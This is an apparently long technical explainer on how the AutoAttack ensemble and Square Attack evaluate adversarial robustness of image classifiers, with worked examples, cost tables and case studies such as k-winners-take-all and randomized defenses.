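| 6,001 to 8,000 (not reached) | 3 | 2 |
| 8,001 to 10,000 (not reached) | 2 | 1 |

On either schedule, the run ends before the squares shrink to their smallest size. A square 4 pixels wide covers 16 pixels and changes them all in the same direction within each color channel. AutoAttack's version can still produce finer patterns by overlapping squares, but it has no phase in which it adjusts one or two pixels at a time.

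The timetable affects how strong the attack is. Yatsura and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose the size of each square from the number of queries used and the share of recent squares that had helped. A second network chose the colors. They trained both on one CIFAR-10 model using its gradients, then attacked other models using only their output scores. Compared with the hand-designed timetables, including AutoAttack's, their version lowered measured robust accuracy by up to 5.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10. That result is for Square Attack alone, and the robust accuracy measured by the whole ensemble falls only if the stronger version breaks images that the three white-box attacks missed.

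### The cost of an image that survives

A forward pass computes the model's scores for an image, and a backward pass computes a gradient. APGD needs one of each per iteration. FAB-T needs at least that much, and Square Attack needs only forward passes. Leaving aside a few passes for setting up, an image that survives all four attacks costs:

| Attack | Runs | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
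| APGD-CE | 1 run of 100 iterations | 100 | 100 |
| APGD-T | 9 runs of 100 iterations | 900 | 900 |
| FAB-T | 9 runs of 100 iterations | at least 900 | at least 900 |
| Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | | at least 6,900 | at least 1,900 |

Square Attack accounts for up to 72% of the forward passes. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb, Square Attack takes a little under half of the total time.

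Robust models take the most computation to evaluate, because more images reach the last attack. If 6,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images survive all four attacks, those images alone require more than 41 million forward passes.

### Ten images

AutoAttack first sets aside the images that the model already mislabels. It then runs APGD-CE on the rest, APGD-T on the images that APGD-CE failed to break, and each of the other two attacks in turn on the images that are still unbroken. The final score is the share of all test images that the model labeled correctly at the start and that no attack broke.

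The following invented example has ten images. A "yes" means that the attack would break the image if it ran on its own.

| Image | Correct at the start? | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
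| 7 | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 8 | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| 9 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 10 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| **Robust accuracy** | **90%** | **60%** | **40%** | **40%** | **60%** |

The model classifies only images 9 and 10 correctly under all four attacks, so the combined score is 20%, half the lowest individual score. APGD-T and FAB-T have the same score but succeed on different images. Averaging the four individual scores would give 50%, which would overstate the model's robustness, because an attacker can try all four methods and keep whichever works.

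The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the Atzmon model. FAB-T alone left 40.73% of the 10,000 test images correctly classified and the ensemble left 40.22%, so the other attacks broke 51 images that FAB-T had missed.

Each attack's marginal contribution, the further drop it causes on images that the earlier attacks failed to break, depends on the order. Here are the contributions in the standard order and in reverse, in percentage points:

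| Attack | Standard order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 30 | 0 |
| APGD-T | 20 | 10 |
| FAB-T | 10 | 30 |
| Square Attack | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 70 |

If each attack breaks the same images whenever it runs, the order cannot change the combined score, but it can change which attack is credited with each image. Square Attack breaks images 2, 5 and 8, but in the standard order APGD-CE has already broken image 2 and APGD-T has already broken image 5. An attack contributes least when it runs last, because it is then credited only with images that no other attack can break.

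Square Attack may therefore break many images by itself even when its contribution is zero. To find out how many, an evaluator has to use the setting that runs each attack separately on all the images. In *Less is More*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues consider the contributions of AutoAttack's individual components too little explored, despite its wide use as a standard.

All four attacks involve some randomness, so a second run may break a slightly different set of images. The user can fix the random seed to make a run repeatable.

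Combining attacks that work differently is useful because each one can fail badly on some models. Croce and Hein tested 49 models and compared each attack with the best of the four on the same model. In its worst case, APGD-T was almost 12 percentage points behind the best attack, while FAB-T was 59 points behind, Square Attack 70 and APGD-CE 89. At least one of the four attacks worked well on every model.

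### Versions

"AutoAttack" refers to several sets of attacks. The first release, in early 2020, used untargeted versions of APGD with DLR and of FAB. According to the documentation of the released code, *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), targeted versions replaced these in August 2020 to handle datasets with many classes and to make the evaluation faster and more accurate. Scores from before that month therefore come from a different ensemble, even if they were reported under the same name.

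The main versions now are:

| Version | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Standard, for l∞ and l2 | APGD-CE (1 run), APGD-T (9 targets), FAB-T (9 targets), Square Attack (5,000 queries) |
| Plus | The standard attacks, with 5 restarts for APGD-CE, and untargeted APGD-DLR and FAB with 5 restarts each |
| Rand, for randomized defenses | APGD-CE and untargeted APGD-DLR (1 run each), with gradients averaged over 20 passes |
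| Standard, for l1 | The same four types of attack, with APGD and Square Attack adapted to l1 |

The l1 version, from March 2021, gives APGD-CE five restarts and reduces APGD-T to five targets. A custom setting lets the user choose the attacks and their restarts, so a paper that reports a custom run should list both.

The rand version contains no gradient-free attack, although the original paper used one. For that paper, Croce and Hein modified Square Attack to keep a new square only if it improved the average loss over 20 forward passes. Because each query then took 20 times as much computation, they reduced the run to 1,000 iterations. They left out FAB because it stops on or very near the decision boundary, where a small random variation in the classifier can undo the misclassification.

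The paper reports a result for the modified Square Attack on only one model, an ensemble with random noise. The attack left 78.6% robust accuracy, compared with 48.8% for APGD-CE, so dropping it was understandable. Still, one result is weak evidence for leaving gradient-free attacks out of all tests of randomized defenses. Averaging 20 gradients reduces the effect of randomness, but it doesn't help if the defense also makes the scores flat, because all 20 gradients are then zero.

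The released code also differs from the paper in how it decides whether an attack on a randomized model has succeeded. For the paper, Croce and Hein classified each altered image five times and reported the average accuracy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAttackFix* that the code classifies each image only once, which they say makes AutoAttack weaker against models with random outputs. If the model mislabels an image once by chance, AutoAttack marks the image as broken and the later attacks skip it, even if the model would usually classify it correctly. Their modified version changes how the code selects adversarial examples.

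### A minimal test

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense", and explicitly not as the ultimate attack. Their results support the recommendation. For 48 of the 49 models without randomness, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded ten percentage points. Some of the original figures came from only part of the test set, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

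The exception was a CIFAR-10 model by Qin and colleagues (2019). They had measured a robust accuracy of 52.81%, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%. Their evaluation used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, or 36,000 gradient steps per image, while AutoAttack's three white-box attacks take 1,900 iterations in total.

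## Which published defenses lost accuracy only under Square Attack?

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models and compared the robust accuracy under each attack with the figure the model's designers had reported. On three models, all for MNIST, only Square Attack brought accuracy below the reported figure, and only by about one percentage point. Square Attack lowered accuracy far more on a CIFAR-10 network with k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) activations, but two white-box attacks also brought that network well below its reported accuracy.

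Whether a defense failed "only" under Square Attack therefore depends on the comparison:

| | MNIST (9 models) | CIFAR and ImageNet (40 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack went below the reported figure | 9 | 7 |
| Square Attack did so, and no white-box attack did | 3 | 0 |
| Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks | 9, including one tie | 1 |

The first row adds up to 16 models, one fewer than Croce and Hein give in their text. APGD-T lowered accuracy below the reported figure on 45 models, and FAB-T did so on 39.

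One of the seven CIFAR models in the first row is the k-WTA network. On the other six, APGD-T lowered accuracy much further than Square Attack did. For example, Zhang and Xu reported 68.7% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 model. APGD-CE left it at 71.40%, Square Attack at 66.88% and APGD-T at 37.54%. An evaluator who ran only APGD-CE and Square Attack would have credited the black-box attack with exposing the model's weakness, although APGD-T, a better white-box attack, lowered accuracy almost 30 points further.

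### Three MNIST models

These are the three models on which Square Attack alone went below the reported figure. The l∞ limit is 0.3.

| Model | Reported | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square Attack | All four | Drop from reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal et al. | 93.88% | 94.79% | 93.93% | 97.03% | 92.88% | 92.83% | 1.05 points |
| Ding et al. | 92.59% | 94.58% | 94.62% | 95.37% | 91.42% | 91.40% | 1.19 points |
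| Mądry et al. | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 1.12 points |

Ding and Mądry used forms of adversarial training. Gowal trained a network for certification.

Croce and Hein give each white-box attack's result separately, but not the combined result of all three, which could be lower than any of them. This could easily matter for the Gowal model, where APGD-T left 9,393 of the 10,000 test images correctly classified and the reported figure corresponds to 9,388. If APGD-CE and FAB-T caused the model to misclassify just six of those 9,393 images, the combined white-box result was also below the reported figure. This would have required 96 images for the Mądry model and 200 for the Ding model.

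More restarts would also have shortened the list. In a separate experiment, Croce and Hein ran APGD-CE with five restarts instead of one, which reduced the Gowal model to 93.81% and the Mądry model to 89.40%, both below their reported figures. White-box attacks had already reduced the Mądry model to 88.13% in the competition mentioned earlier, which is lower than Square Attack's result here. Only the Ding model, at 93.51%, stayed above its reported figure, so it is the only one of the 49 that still fits the strict description. The four extra runs had lowered its accuracy under APGD-CE by more than a point, and a longer white-box attack might have removed it from the list too.

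A one-point drop is also weak evidence of how well a defense works. Croce and Hein note that some designers tested their defenses on only part of the test set. On a random sample of 1,000 images, a robust accuracy of 93% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is almost as large as the drop.

### The strongest attack on MNIST

A model's place on that short list depends partly on how thoroughly its designers tested it. If they ran strong white-box attacks themselves, AutoAttack's white-box attacks have little left to find, and any further drop has to come from Square Attack. If they tested it weakly, every attack goes below their figure. A comparison of the attacks with one another avoids this problem:

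| MNIST model | Reported | Best white-box attack in AutoAttack | APGD-CE, 5 restarts | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang et al. (2020) | 96.38% | 94.88% | 94.58% | 93.97% |
| Gowal et al. | 93.88% | 93.93% | 93.81% | 92.88% |
| TRADES | 95.60% | 93.58% | 93.14% | 92.97% |
| Ding et al. | 92.59% | 94.58% | 93.51% | 91.42% |
| Atzmon et al. | 97.35% | 94.16% | 98.79% | 90.86% |
| Mądry et al. | 89.62% | 90.57% | 89.40% | 88.56% |
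| Jang et al. | 94.61% | 93.56% | 92.45% | 88.00% |
| Wong et al. | 88.77% | 86.34% | 84.74% | 83.07% |
| Taghanaki et al. | 64.25% | 0.00% | 23.83% | 0.00% |

Square Attack was the strongest attack on eight models and tied with APGD-T on the ninth, the Taghanaki model. Both attacks broke every image on that model and FAB-T broke all but one, so any of the three would have revealed that the defense had failed.

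The Jang model is better evidence for Square Attack than any of the three on the short list. The best white-box attack brought its accuracy only about one point below the reported figure, while Square Attack brought it 6.6 points below. The model isn't on the short list because the white-box attacks also brought its accuracy below the reported figure.

On these nine models, Square Attack alone was nearly as good as the whole ensemble. The three white-box attacks together broke at most 16 images per model that Square Attack had missed. But some of its lead may come from extra computation. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, the 900 iterations of APGD-T take about as long as 2,700 queries, and Square Attack was allowed 5,000.

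### The k-winners-take-all activation

An activation function transforms the values that one layer of a network computes before the next layer uses them. Most image classifiers use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and keeps the rest. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed a function that keeps only the k largest values in a layer:

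φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is one of the k largest values in y, and 0 otherwise

If a layer computes (5, 2, 4, −1) and k is 2, k-WTA passes on (5, 0, 4, 0), while ReLU would pass on (5, 2, 4, 0). k is a fixed share of each layer's values, called the sparsity ratio. At a ratio of 0.1, a layer with 1,000 values keeps 100.

A value is already close to zero when ReLU starts setting it to zero, so the output changes gradually. Under k-WTA, a value is set to zero when another overtakes it, and both may be large at that moment. The next layer then loses one large input and gains another, usually with quite different weights, so its output jumps. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, even a small change to the input will very probably alter which values are kept. The wider the layer, the smaller the change needed. A low sparsity ratio makes the jumps larger.

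Xiao and colleagues introduced these jumps deliberately, so that adversarial examples would be "evasive rather than eliminated". The examples would still exist, but there would be too many jumps for an attacker to find them by following a gradient. The network can still learn because training changes only the weights, not the image, and this causes far fewer jumps.

### A gradient that points the wrong way

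A layer with three units and k = 1 is enough to show how k-WTA misleads an attack. Let x be the change to one color value, between −8 and 8 brightness levels, and suppose the units compute

A = 4.1 + 0.1x

B = 4.0 + 0.3x

C = 1.0

The next layer adds A and C and subtracts B to get the margin, which is the correct class's lead over the best wrong class. ReLU keeps all three values because they are positive, while k-WTA keeps only the largest and sets the other two to zero.

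| Change x | A | B | C | Winner | Margin with k-WTA | Margin with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 3.30 | 1.60 | 1.00 | A | 3.30 | 2.70 |
| 0 | 4.10 | 4.00 | 1.00 | A | 4.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.4 | 4.14 | 4.12 | 1.00 | A | 4.14 | 1.02 |
| 0.6 | 4.16 | 4.18 | 1.00 | B | −4.18 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 4.90 | 6.40 | 1.00 | B | −6.40 | −0.50 |

As x increases from 0.4 to 0.6 brightness levels, unit B overtakes unit A, the k-WTA margin falls from 4.14 to −4.18, and the label changes. But at x = 0 the margin rises with x at a rate of 0.1 per level, so an attack that follows the gradient lowers x. It ends at x = −8, where the margin is still 3.30, and fails to change the label.

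In the earlier staircase example, the gradient was zero, so PGD did not move. With k-WTA, PGD moves steadily in the wrong direction. With ReLU, the gradient at x = 0 correctly points toward larger x, and the label changes at 5.5. The k-WTA version is easier to fool because a change of just over 0.5 is enough, but it appears safer when tested with PGD.

FAB-T would do no better on this example. It would use the margin and its slope to place the decision boundary 41 levels below the starting point, far outside the limit, but the real boundary is half a level above the starting point. Square Attack would try x = 8 or x = −8 and keep whichever gave the lower margin.

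PGD with a random start would succeed in nearly half of all runs here, because any start above 0.5 already produces the wrong label. A trained k-WTA network is much harder to search because the winners change at many points and in every direction. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues plotted the margin of such a network along a random direction in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The margin jumped from one plateau to another even though no pixel changed by more than 0.1% of its range, about a quarter of a brightness level. The gradient on each plateau was accurate only for that plateau.

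### Why the designers' tests missed the problem

Xiao and colleagues tested their networks with 40 steps of PGD and 20 steps each of three other gradient-based attacks. An adversarially trained DenseNet-121 image classifier using k-WTA with a sparsity ratio of 0.1 had 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest of these attacks at ε = 0.031. The same architecture with ReLU had 46.3%, so k-WTA appeared to add about six points with almost no downside.

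Xiao and colleagues also knew that a black-box attack that beats the white-box attacks is a sign of obfuscated gradients, so they tested k-WTA with black-box attacks, all of them transfer attacks. In the version they considered strongest, the adversarial examples came from an independently trained copy of the target. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, this attack left 67.2% accuracy, while the best white-box attack left 50.7%. Because the white-box attacks were stronger, Xiao and colleagues concluded that k-WTA did not obfuscate gradients.

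Tramèr and colleagues objected that the black-box test was too weak to support this conclusion. Two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally if they are trained from different random weights, so adversarial examples often fail to transfer between them. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. Tramèr and colleagues thought the most serious gap in the evaluation was that the designers had not tried any attack that queried the k-WTA network itself and used its outputs to improve the image. They also criticized the small number of steps and the lack of restarts.

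*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also tested k-WTA because, if its designers were right, it would be the first defense whose gradient masking stopped both white-box and black-box attacks.

### k-WTA under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein tested the DenseNet-121 released by k-WTA's designers. It labeled 79.28% of unaltered images correctly, while the k-WTA paper gives 81.6% for this architecture. The released network may therefore come from a different training run, which could explain a small part of the drop from the reported robust accuracy.

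| Evaluation of the k-WTA network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reported by the designers | 52.4% |
| FAB-T | 79.28% |
| APGD-CE, 1 run | 39.99% |
| APGD-CE, 5 restarts | 32.38% |
| APGD-T | 32.34% |
| Untargeted APGD with the DLR loss, 5 restarts | 31.27% |
| Square Attack, 1 run of 5,000 queries | 20.44% |
| AutoAttack (all four standard attacks) | 18.50% |
| Square Attack, 10 restarts of 10,000 queries, on 500 images | 8.0% |

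FAB-T broke no images, which is consistent with the three-unit example. APGD-CE and APGD-T did much better and would have been enough to refute the designers' figure. Both still broke far fewer images than Square Attack, which broke about three quarters of those the network had labeled correctly.

Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps on a k-WTA network and saw the loss fluctuate wildly without reliably improving. The attack still found adversarial examples, "seemingly by chance", because each step lands on a new plateau and the network happens to misclassify the inputs on some of them.

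Croce and Hein's step-size experiments are consistent with this. PGD with five restarts and cross-entropy loss reduced the k-WTA network's accuracy to 36.32% with a step size of ε/10 and to 34.19% with a step size of 2ε. On the Mądry network for CIFAR-10, however, 2ε was the least effective step size, leaving accuracy at 46.46% compared with 44.93% for ε/10. This fits their view that such long steps act as a kind of random search.

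Square Attack probably benefits from chance as well. Each new square shifts the network to different plateaus, and the attack keeps the change if the margin falls. Unlike PGD, it never accepts a larger margin to follow a misleading gradient. The last row of the table shows how much more it could find with extra attempts, although the standard error with 500 images is about 1.2 points. The standard AutoAttack run revealed the defense's weakness but still overstated its robustness by about ten points.

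Square Attack's marginal contribution is less certain than it appears in the table. The best white-box attack in the standard ensemble left robust accuracy at 32.34%, and all four attacks together left it at 18.50%, so Square Attack lowered it by at most 13.8 points beyond the other three. Its contribution is smaller if APGD-CE broke images that APGD-T had not. It is unlikely to be much smaller, because additional gradient runs tended to break the same images again. Five runs of APGD-CE left robust accuracy at 32.38%, but it would have fallen to about 3% if each run had succeeded independently on half of the correctly labeled images.

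### An adaptive attack on k-WTA

Tramèr and colleagues reasoned that an attacker should ignore individual plateaus and look for the general slope across many of them. At each of 100 steps, their attack drew 20,000 random changes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the attack limit. It averaged the information from those points and moved the image in the resulting direction.

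In the three-unit example, a finite difference over a short distance moves the attack in the same wrong direction as PGD. The margins at x = −0.1 and x = 0.1 are 4.09 and 4.11, so the slope is again 0.1 and the attack lowers x. Over a longer distance, the margins at x = −3 and x = 3 are 3.8 and −4.9, so the slope is −1.45 and the attack correctly raises x.

The sources differ on what Tramèr and colleagues averaged. In their text, they propose finite differences over a wide region, but their formula averages ordinary gradients computed at random points. *Beware the Black-Box* describes the attack as white-box PGD with a better gradient estimate. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a SecML-Torch tutorial, reimplements the attack using only queries and finite differences.

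Ordinary gradients differ from finite differences on a network with jumps because they measure the slope on either side of a jump but leave out the jump itself. In the three-unit example, averaging ordinary gradients around x = 0 gives about −0.09, which has the right sign but is much smaller in magnitude than the −1.45 from the wide finite difference.

Xiao and colleagues had claimed 13.1% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 with k-WTA and about 50% for the same network with adversarial training. The adaptive attack reduced these to 0% and 0.16%. AutoAttack's 18.50% was for a different network, a DenseNet-121, so the 0.16% doesn't directly correct it. Together with the 8.0% from a longer run of Square Attack, however, the 0.16% suggests that the DenseNet's true robustness is also close to zero.

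The adaptive attack also needed far more computation than Square Attack. It evaluated the network at 20,000 points in each of 100 steps, or two million times per image. The ten longer runs of Square Attack in the table used at most 100,000 queries.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that k-WTA had made adversarial training worse. Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18, which does not use k-WTA, keeps 43.21% robust accuracy under the full AutoAttack. Xiao and colleagues trained with eight steps of PGD. The k-WTA activation probably kept PGD from finding useful adversarial examples during training, just as it did during testing, so the network had few to learn from.

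### Small gaps at a large ε

The MNIST results have a different explanation. Square Attack was the strongest attack there too, but it broke a much smaller share of the images that had survived the best white-box attack. That share was up to 43% for the k-WTA network, but at most 1.2% for the Gowal model, 2.3% for the Mądry model and 3.4% for the Ding model. The Jang model had the highest share of the four MNIST models, at 6%.

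For one MNIST model, a formal proof shows that nearly all the remaining robustness is real. Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained the network for certification, and a verifier proved that its robust accuracy is at least 93.32%. The best white-box attack in AutoAttack gave an upper bound of 94.88%, and the full ensemble lowered it to 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 points. Square Attack helped to narrow that range without discrediting the defense. FAB-T left 96.84% accuracy on the same model, which shows that a gradient-based attack can perform poorly even against a provably robust network.

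The white-box attacks probably missed some adversarial examples on MNIST because the set of allowed perturbations is so large. A limit of 0.3 lets an attacker change each pixel by about 76 brightness levels, compared with 8 on CIFAR-10. A larger set can contain more separate peaks in the loss, and each run of a gradient attack climbs only one of them.

The effect of restarts supports this explanation. Going from one run of APGD-CE to five lowered accuracy by 1.17 points on the Mądry network for MNIST, but by only 0.19 on the Mądry network for CIFAR-10. Restarts also reduced Square Attack's lead on most of the MNIST models. On TRADES, the lead fell from 0.61 points over the best white-box attack in AutoAttack to 0.17 over APGD-CE with five restarts. The gradients on these models are useful, but a single run doesn't explore enough of the allowed set.

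The Atzmon model is an exception because extra runs of APGD-CE barely lowered its accuracy, probably due to the scale of its output scores, as with its CIFAR-10 counterpart. Its accuracy was 98.79% after five restarts of APGD-CE, 94.16% after APGD-T, and 90.86% after Square Attack. A poorly chosen loss therefore explains only part of the gap between APGD-CE and Square Attack.

### A compression defense from 2025

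Many designers now run AutoAttack before they publish, so they can find a weakness to Square Attack themselves. This makes it less likely that another defense like k-WTA will appear with a high reported score, but the underlying problem remains.

*Keep It Real* (2025) examines defenses that pass an image through a learned compression model before classifying it, to try to remove an attacker's changes. One of these models, Hyperprior, resists attacks that compute gradients through the compression step well, but its robust accuracy collapses under black-box attacks. The paper describes this pattern as classic gradient masking.

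Hyperprior also fails when an attacker replaces the gradient of the compression step with an approximation, as Athalye and colleagues did against thermometer encoding, so a black-box attack was one of several ways to expose its weakness. Another compression model in the same tests, designed to produce more realistic images, stayed robust across the attacks. At a limit of 16/255, the approximate gradient sometimes worked better than the true one even on that model. *Keep It Real* suggests that true gradients become less useful when the altered images no longer resemble the training data.

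## When does a Square Attack success reveal gradient obfuscation?

If Square Attack breaks more images than a white-box attack, the robust accuracy measured by the white-box attack was too high. The model's gradients may or may not be the reason. The comparison can correctly indicate gradient obfuscation, miss it, or suggest it where there is none. Croce and Hein's results contain examples of all three.

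Both attacks overstate robustness. If r is a model's true robust accuracy, the white-box attack gives r + a and Square Attack gives r + b, where a and b are their errors. An alarm occurs only when b is smaller than a, and the white-box score is then too high by at least the gap between the two scores. If there is no alarm, Square Attack did no better than the white-box attack, and both errors may still be large.

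### Seven alarms on CIFAR-10

Croce and Hein tested 31 deterministic CIFAR-10 models under l∞ limits. Square Attack beat APGD-CE on seven of them. The last two columns below come from a separate experiment in which PGD always used a step size of ε/10, 100 iterations and five restarts, so only the loss differs.

| Model | APGD-CE | Square Attack | APGD-T | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, CW loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
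| Pang et al. (2020) | 89.48% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 85.72% | 1.88% |
| Atzmon et al. | 79.67% | 47.99% | 41.16% | 78.94% | 40.37% |
| Pang et al. (2020), adversarially trained | 57.07% | 49.73% | 43.50% | 56.02% | 44.40% |
| Zhang and Wang | 64.42% | 59.12% | 37.29% | 67.38% | 55.98% |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.40% | 66.88% | 37.54% | 71.69% | 67.00% |
| Wang and Zhang, second model | 69.62% | 66.77% | 29.73% | 69.63% | 66.49% |
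| k-WTA | 39.99% | 20.44% | 32.34% | 36.32% | 35.77% |

Most papers at the time relied on PGD or a weaker attack. An evaluator who ran only cross-entropy PGD on the first model would have measured about 86% robust accuracy, and Square Attack would have shown that this was at least 50 percentage points too high.

True robust accuracy is unknown for these models, but AutoAttack's combined score is a reasonable substitute. Measured against that score, APGD-CE overestimated robust accuracy by more than ten points on nine of the 31 models. Square Attack flagged seven of those nine and none of the other 22. That is a good record for such a simple comparison, although a non-robust model would count as sound if all four attacks failed to break it.

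The gap between Square Attack and APGD-CE is a poor guide to how much APGD-CE overestimates robustness. On Wang and Zhang's second model, Square Attack's score was only 2.85 points below APGD-CE's, but the combined score was 26.93%, almost 43 points below APGD-CE's.

### What was wrong with the gradients

APGD-T beat Square Attack on six of the seven models, so those six had gradients that an attacker could use. The two PGD columns help show why APGD-CE used those gradients badly.

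On the first three models, PGD was weak mainly because of its loss. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to CW brought PGD within two points of AutoAttack's combined score. The gradients of the class scores were informative, but cross-entropy had made them useless.

The next three models are harder to classify because their gradients were misleading under some losses and useful under others. Switching PGD to the CW loss lowered robust accuracy by only 3 to 11 points, leaving it far above the accuracy under APGD-T. Untargeted APGD with the DLR loss did better, lowering accuracy to 49.0%, 49.4% and 36.6%, and choosing target classes lowered these figures by another 7 to 12 points.

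Only k-WTA fits the usual idea of gradient obfuscation. Changing the loss made almost no difference on that model, and Square Attack still beat every white-box attack in the ensemble by a wide margin. When Square Attack beats cross-entropy PGD, it is therefore worth trying another loss and targeted attacks before attributing the result to the model's gradients in general.

### A better white-box attack can remove the alarm

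For the three intermediate models, the alarm also depended on PGD's step size. Croce and Hein's experiments included cross-entropy PGD with a step of 2ε:

| Model | PGD, step ε/10 | PGD, step 2ε | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | 67.38% | 57.31% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Zhang and Xu | 71.69% | 62.52% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang, second model | 69.63% | 61.03% | 66.77% | 26.93% |

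Square Attack raises an alarm on all three models with the short step but on none with the long step, even though PGD's score is still 21 to 34 points too high with the long step. An evaluator who tuned the step size carefully would have had a more accurate score but no warning that it was still too high.

The two models on which Square Attack did not reveal a large APGD-CE error had similar results. Kim and Wang's model kept 56.64% accuracy under APGD-CE and 61.30% under Square Attack, but only 34.22% under AutoAttack. For Wang and Zhang's first model, the figures were 59.09%, 64.22% and 29.35%. For both models, accuracy under APGD-CE was more than 20 points higher than under AutoAttack, and the gap between Square Attack and AutoAttack was even larger.

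### When Square Attack itself fails

Square Attack can do badly even on models with almost no robustness:

| Model | Accuracy without attack | APGD-CE | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan et al. (2020) | 93.79% | 2.06% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Pang et al. (2019), without adversarial training | 93.44% | 0.18% | 88.55% | 0.00% |

The limit was 8/255 for the first model and 0.02, about 5 brightness levels, for the second. Square Attack, a black-box search, broke only about 5% of the images that the Pang model had labeled correctly, while the gradient-based APGD-CE broke almost all of them. Someone who trusted only black-box attacks, perhaps out of concern about obfuscation, would have greatly overestimated the robustness of both models.

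Square Attack searches very little of the allowed set. Even if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image could only go up or down by ε, there would be about 10 to the power 925 combinations, and AutoAttack's version tries 5,000. It also rejects any square that doesn't immediately lower the margin, even if that square would have helped when combined with a later one. A short search can therefore miss a lot, as the longer run on k-WTA showed.

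Square Attack is usually weaker than the full AutoAttack ensemble, even on models without apparent gradient obfuscation. Of the 22 models on which accuracy under APGD-CE was within ten points of accuracy under the ensemble, 18 kept more than 30% robust accuracy. On these 18, accuracy under Square Attack alone was 6 to 14 points higher than under the ensemble. If a white-box attack overestimated robust accuracy by five points, an evaluator would therefore usually miss the error by comparing only its overall accuracy figure with Square Attack's.

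Comparing the attacks image by image is more sensitive, because it counts the images that only Square Attack broke. AutoAttack's code warns the user when such images exceed 0.2% of the test set. But this count also depends on the white-box attacks. For the six CIFAR-10 models on which APGD-T beat Square Attack, Square Attack's marginal contribution was at most 2.2 points, and at most 0.02 for two of them.

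### Alarms without obfuscation

Square Attack also raised an alarm on the MNIST model with a formal guarantee. The alarm was correct in that APGD-T had missed some adversarial examples, but the guarantee implies that APGD-T's score for this model was at most 1.56 points too high, so the model had no serious hidden weakness.

A Square Attack success like this still finds valid adversarial examples, but it isn't evidence of gradient obfuscation. The gradient search may have been too short, as on most of the MNIST models, so extra restarts are an obvious check.

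However, the check does not sharply separate gradient masking from a hard search problem. On the logit pairing models for MNIST, PGD also roughly matched Square Attack, but only with up to 10,000 restarts. Andriushchenko and colleagues class those models as cases of gradient masking, which seems reasonable given how many restarts PGD needed. Five restarts and a gain of one point suggest a hard search problem, while thousands of restarts and a gain of 25 points or more suggest gradients that are rarely useful to the attack. Many models could fall between these extremes.

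### Randomized defenses

A white-box attacker can average gradients over several runs of a randomized defense, a method called expectation over transformation. Athalye and colleagues used it against stochastic activation pruning.

Suppose one entry of the average gradient is +1, and each random draw adds noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single gradient has the correct sign about 63% of the time. Averaging 20 draws reduces the standard deviation to 3/√20, or about 0.67, and the sign is then correct about 93% of the time. PGD under an l∞ limit uses only the signs of the gradient, so averaging makes its steps much more reliable.

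Croce and Hein tested several randomized models on CIFAR-10:

| Model | Limit | Accuracy without attack | APGD-CE | Square Attack | All attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| En₅RN | 8/255 | 82.39% | 48.81% | 78.61% | 45.56% |
| JEM-0 | 8/255 | 92.82% | 7.19% | 73.12% | 6.36% |
| JEM-0 | 4/255 | 92.82% | 42.98% | 89.52% | 42.55% |

JEM-0 has the most striking gap, almost 67 points at the larger limit, but that gap is weak evidence about noise. Croce and Hein found that randomness had little influence on this model, so they used the ordinary deterministic attacks with five restarts. Something other than randomness must therefore explain most of Square Attack's poor result. They then reused the altered images on two related models, JEM-1 and JEM-10, so those results don't show how well Square Attack can search a noisy model either.

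En₅RN, the ensemble with random noise, is better evidence. The averaging version of Square Attack succeeded on fewer than 4% of the test images against it, though the attack's shorter run may have contributed to this low rate as well as the noise.

Square Attack is also at a disadvantage against noise because its standard form stops at the first wrong label. The input may then be just across the decision boundary, where the next random draw can restore the correct label. Croce and Hein note that maximizing cross-entropy reduces the model's confidence in the correct class, which helps when one misclassification is not enough.

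### How noise disrupts accepting and rejecting

Square Attack depends on comparing two margins, and noise affects both. Suppose the correct class leads one other class by 6, and a defense adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each logit. A single reading of the margin then has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If a new square lowers the true margin by 0.1, the new image's reading will be lower than a fresh reading of the current image only 52% of the time.

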